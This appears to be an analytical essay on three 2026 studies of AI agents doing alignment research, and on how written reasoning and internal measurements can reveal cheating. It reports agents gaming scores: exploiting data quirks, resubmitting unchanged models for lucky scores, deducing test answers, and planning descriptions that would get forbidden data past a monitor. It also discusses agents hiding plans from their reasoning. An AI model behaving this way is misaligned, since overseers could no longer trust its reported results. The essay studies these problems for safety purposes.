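Three studies show what automated researchers can do and how people judged their work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), both from Anthropic, used problems with numerical scores. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended questions that needed judgement.

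| Study | AI authors | Task | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 | Train a strong model with a weak model's labels | Metric: performance gap recovered | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
| Chen and colleagues | Teams of five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 | Reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models | Metric: benchmark scores | Beat the best human idea on all seven kinds that people tried |
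| Kirgis and colleagues | Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper | Judgement of the paper's own authors | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections |

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage in the weak-to-strong study. The two people spent seven days tuning four published methods. According to Anthropic, the agents then worked for five more days, so they could start from the people's code. The agents put in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose methods using the same test that produced the final score.

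The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with the research problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, picked lucky runs and worked out some test answers from the scores they received. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues recommend testing any method found this way on completely new data.

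The best method, developed on people's preferences between chatbot replies, also worked on mathematics and programming. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team then tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance. The metric made it easy to see that the methods worked on the original small models, but it couldn't show how well they would work on other tasks or models.

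The study gives some support to Leike, who is one of its co-authors. The team spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than it would have needed to come up with them. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers were better at checking finished work than at predicting which ideas would work. Wen and colleagues expect harder ideas to appear if developers reward only the score.

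### A stricter test with more benchmarks

Chen and colleagues made their metric harder to exploit. They measured each kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattering users by agreeing with them, on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the agents' method closed, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 40 per cent. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

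The agents never saw the test questions, and each kind of misbehaviour had another benchmark that they didn't know existed. Their top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An AI auditor that held longer conversations with the models found less misbehaviour in almost every case. AI judges graded the audits and some of the benchmarks, so these scores also depend partly on judgement, though the behaviour being judged was fairly recognisable.

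The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to write a proposal. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

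The same question applies to the honesty proposal. If its author tried 150 versions of the training and reported the one that cut false statements to 2 per cent, some of the improvement is probably luck. The reviewers can't tell this from the eighty pages, and rerunning the same test on the same models could reproduce the lucky result, so they need the record of everything the author tried.

Chen and colleagues kept such a record. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system then locked the paper, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code did what the paper described. The record also shows that many methods can contain few different ideas, since 98 per cent of those for reducing flattery used the same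 basic technique.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on an audit of all ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This resembles one step of the plan in which each system helps to align the next. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself, so the audit isn't an independent test of the result, and it covers only kinds of misbehaviour that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a main weakness of the approach, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve.

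### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no benchmark. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed in ways that make a model unreliable. An agent had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and a separate allowance for experiments to write a paper on each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. They had spent months on the same question, so they knew it far better than ordinary reviewers would.

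The agents handled all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they gave up on those hypotheses after small tests, often with hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

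Each agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The reviewer's record doesn't show that AI systems can judge research better than they can do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

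Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question, and the lead researchers say they already doubted that AI was about to start improving itself rapidly. But the graders' complaints were specific, and a rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly the same faults. The twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance of at least a weak acceptance, so they did not consider rejection certain. Most had also expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen.

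The three studies together suggest that current AI researchers do well when they can measure their progress with a score, and badly when they have to judge it for themselves. The honesty proposal requires both abilities. An AI author could plausibly find a training method that reduces false statements to 2 per cent, but these results give the company little reason to trust the AI's theory of why the method will work on a stronger system.

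*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers matter more than intelligence and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It responds to some forecasters who expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, as more capable AI systems make alignment research more productive. The two rejected papers are partial evidence against the position paper's argument, since the agents failed with money and computing power to spare. But Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed experts on its exact question and days of reviewing. A company whose AI systems write thousands of papers would quickly run out of such reviewers, however good the papers were.

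### What written reasoning and internal measurements show

Many current models reason in writing before they act, and people can read that reasoning as evidence of how a proposal was produced. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor search the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others planned how to describe forbidden training data so that the monitor would approve it.

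The finished work alone would have revealed much less. A model with a lucky score looks like a slightly better model, and only the agent's reasoning shows that it knew the model wasn't better. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its problem.

But 39 is only the number the monitor found. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. The model that confirmed the cheating also powered the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

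Clean reasoning is weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning. Suppose a cheating author writes down its plan to cheat 60 per cent of the time and an honest author never writes one. Finding a plan then proves that the author is cheating, but finding none favours honesty by a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). The ratio falls to 1.05 if a cheating author has learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning, as Baker and colleagues' model did, and writes them down only 5 per cent of the time.

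Chen and colleagues propose training AI researchers so that their reasoning more faithfully shows what they are doing, and using benchmarks to measure this. That would be valuable if it worked, but as with other training proxies, a model could do better on the benchmark without becoming more open in cases the benchmark doesn't cover.

Internal measurements are measurements of the activity inside a model instead of what it writes. Carlsmith argues that tools good enough to show what an AI system is trying to do could give people strong evidence that it was doing its best, even on work they couldn't assess. Weaker tools that rule out certain kinds of deception would help too, though he warns that some systems might be able to manipulate their own internal states.

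One of the agents' methods in the weak-to-strong study searched a model's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separated right answers from wrong ones. The pattern it found didn't show which side was right, so the method chose the side that agreed more often with the weak model's labels. A tool for detecting lies in a much stronger system would similarly need some cases in which people already knew whether the system was lying, and those would tend to be the cases that people find easy to judge.

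As of late 2026, written reasoning can expose cheating that an AI author doesn't hide, and internal measurements can add some evidence about kinds of dishonesty for which developers have known examples. Neither can establish what a capable author is trying to do on a question that nobody can check. Even if evaluators knew its motives perfectly, they still wouldn't know whether it was right. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' records and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents had dropped their more appealing claims when the tests went against them, but they still wrote two papers that the experts rejected.
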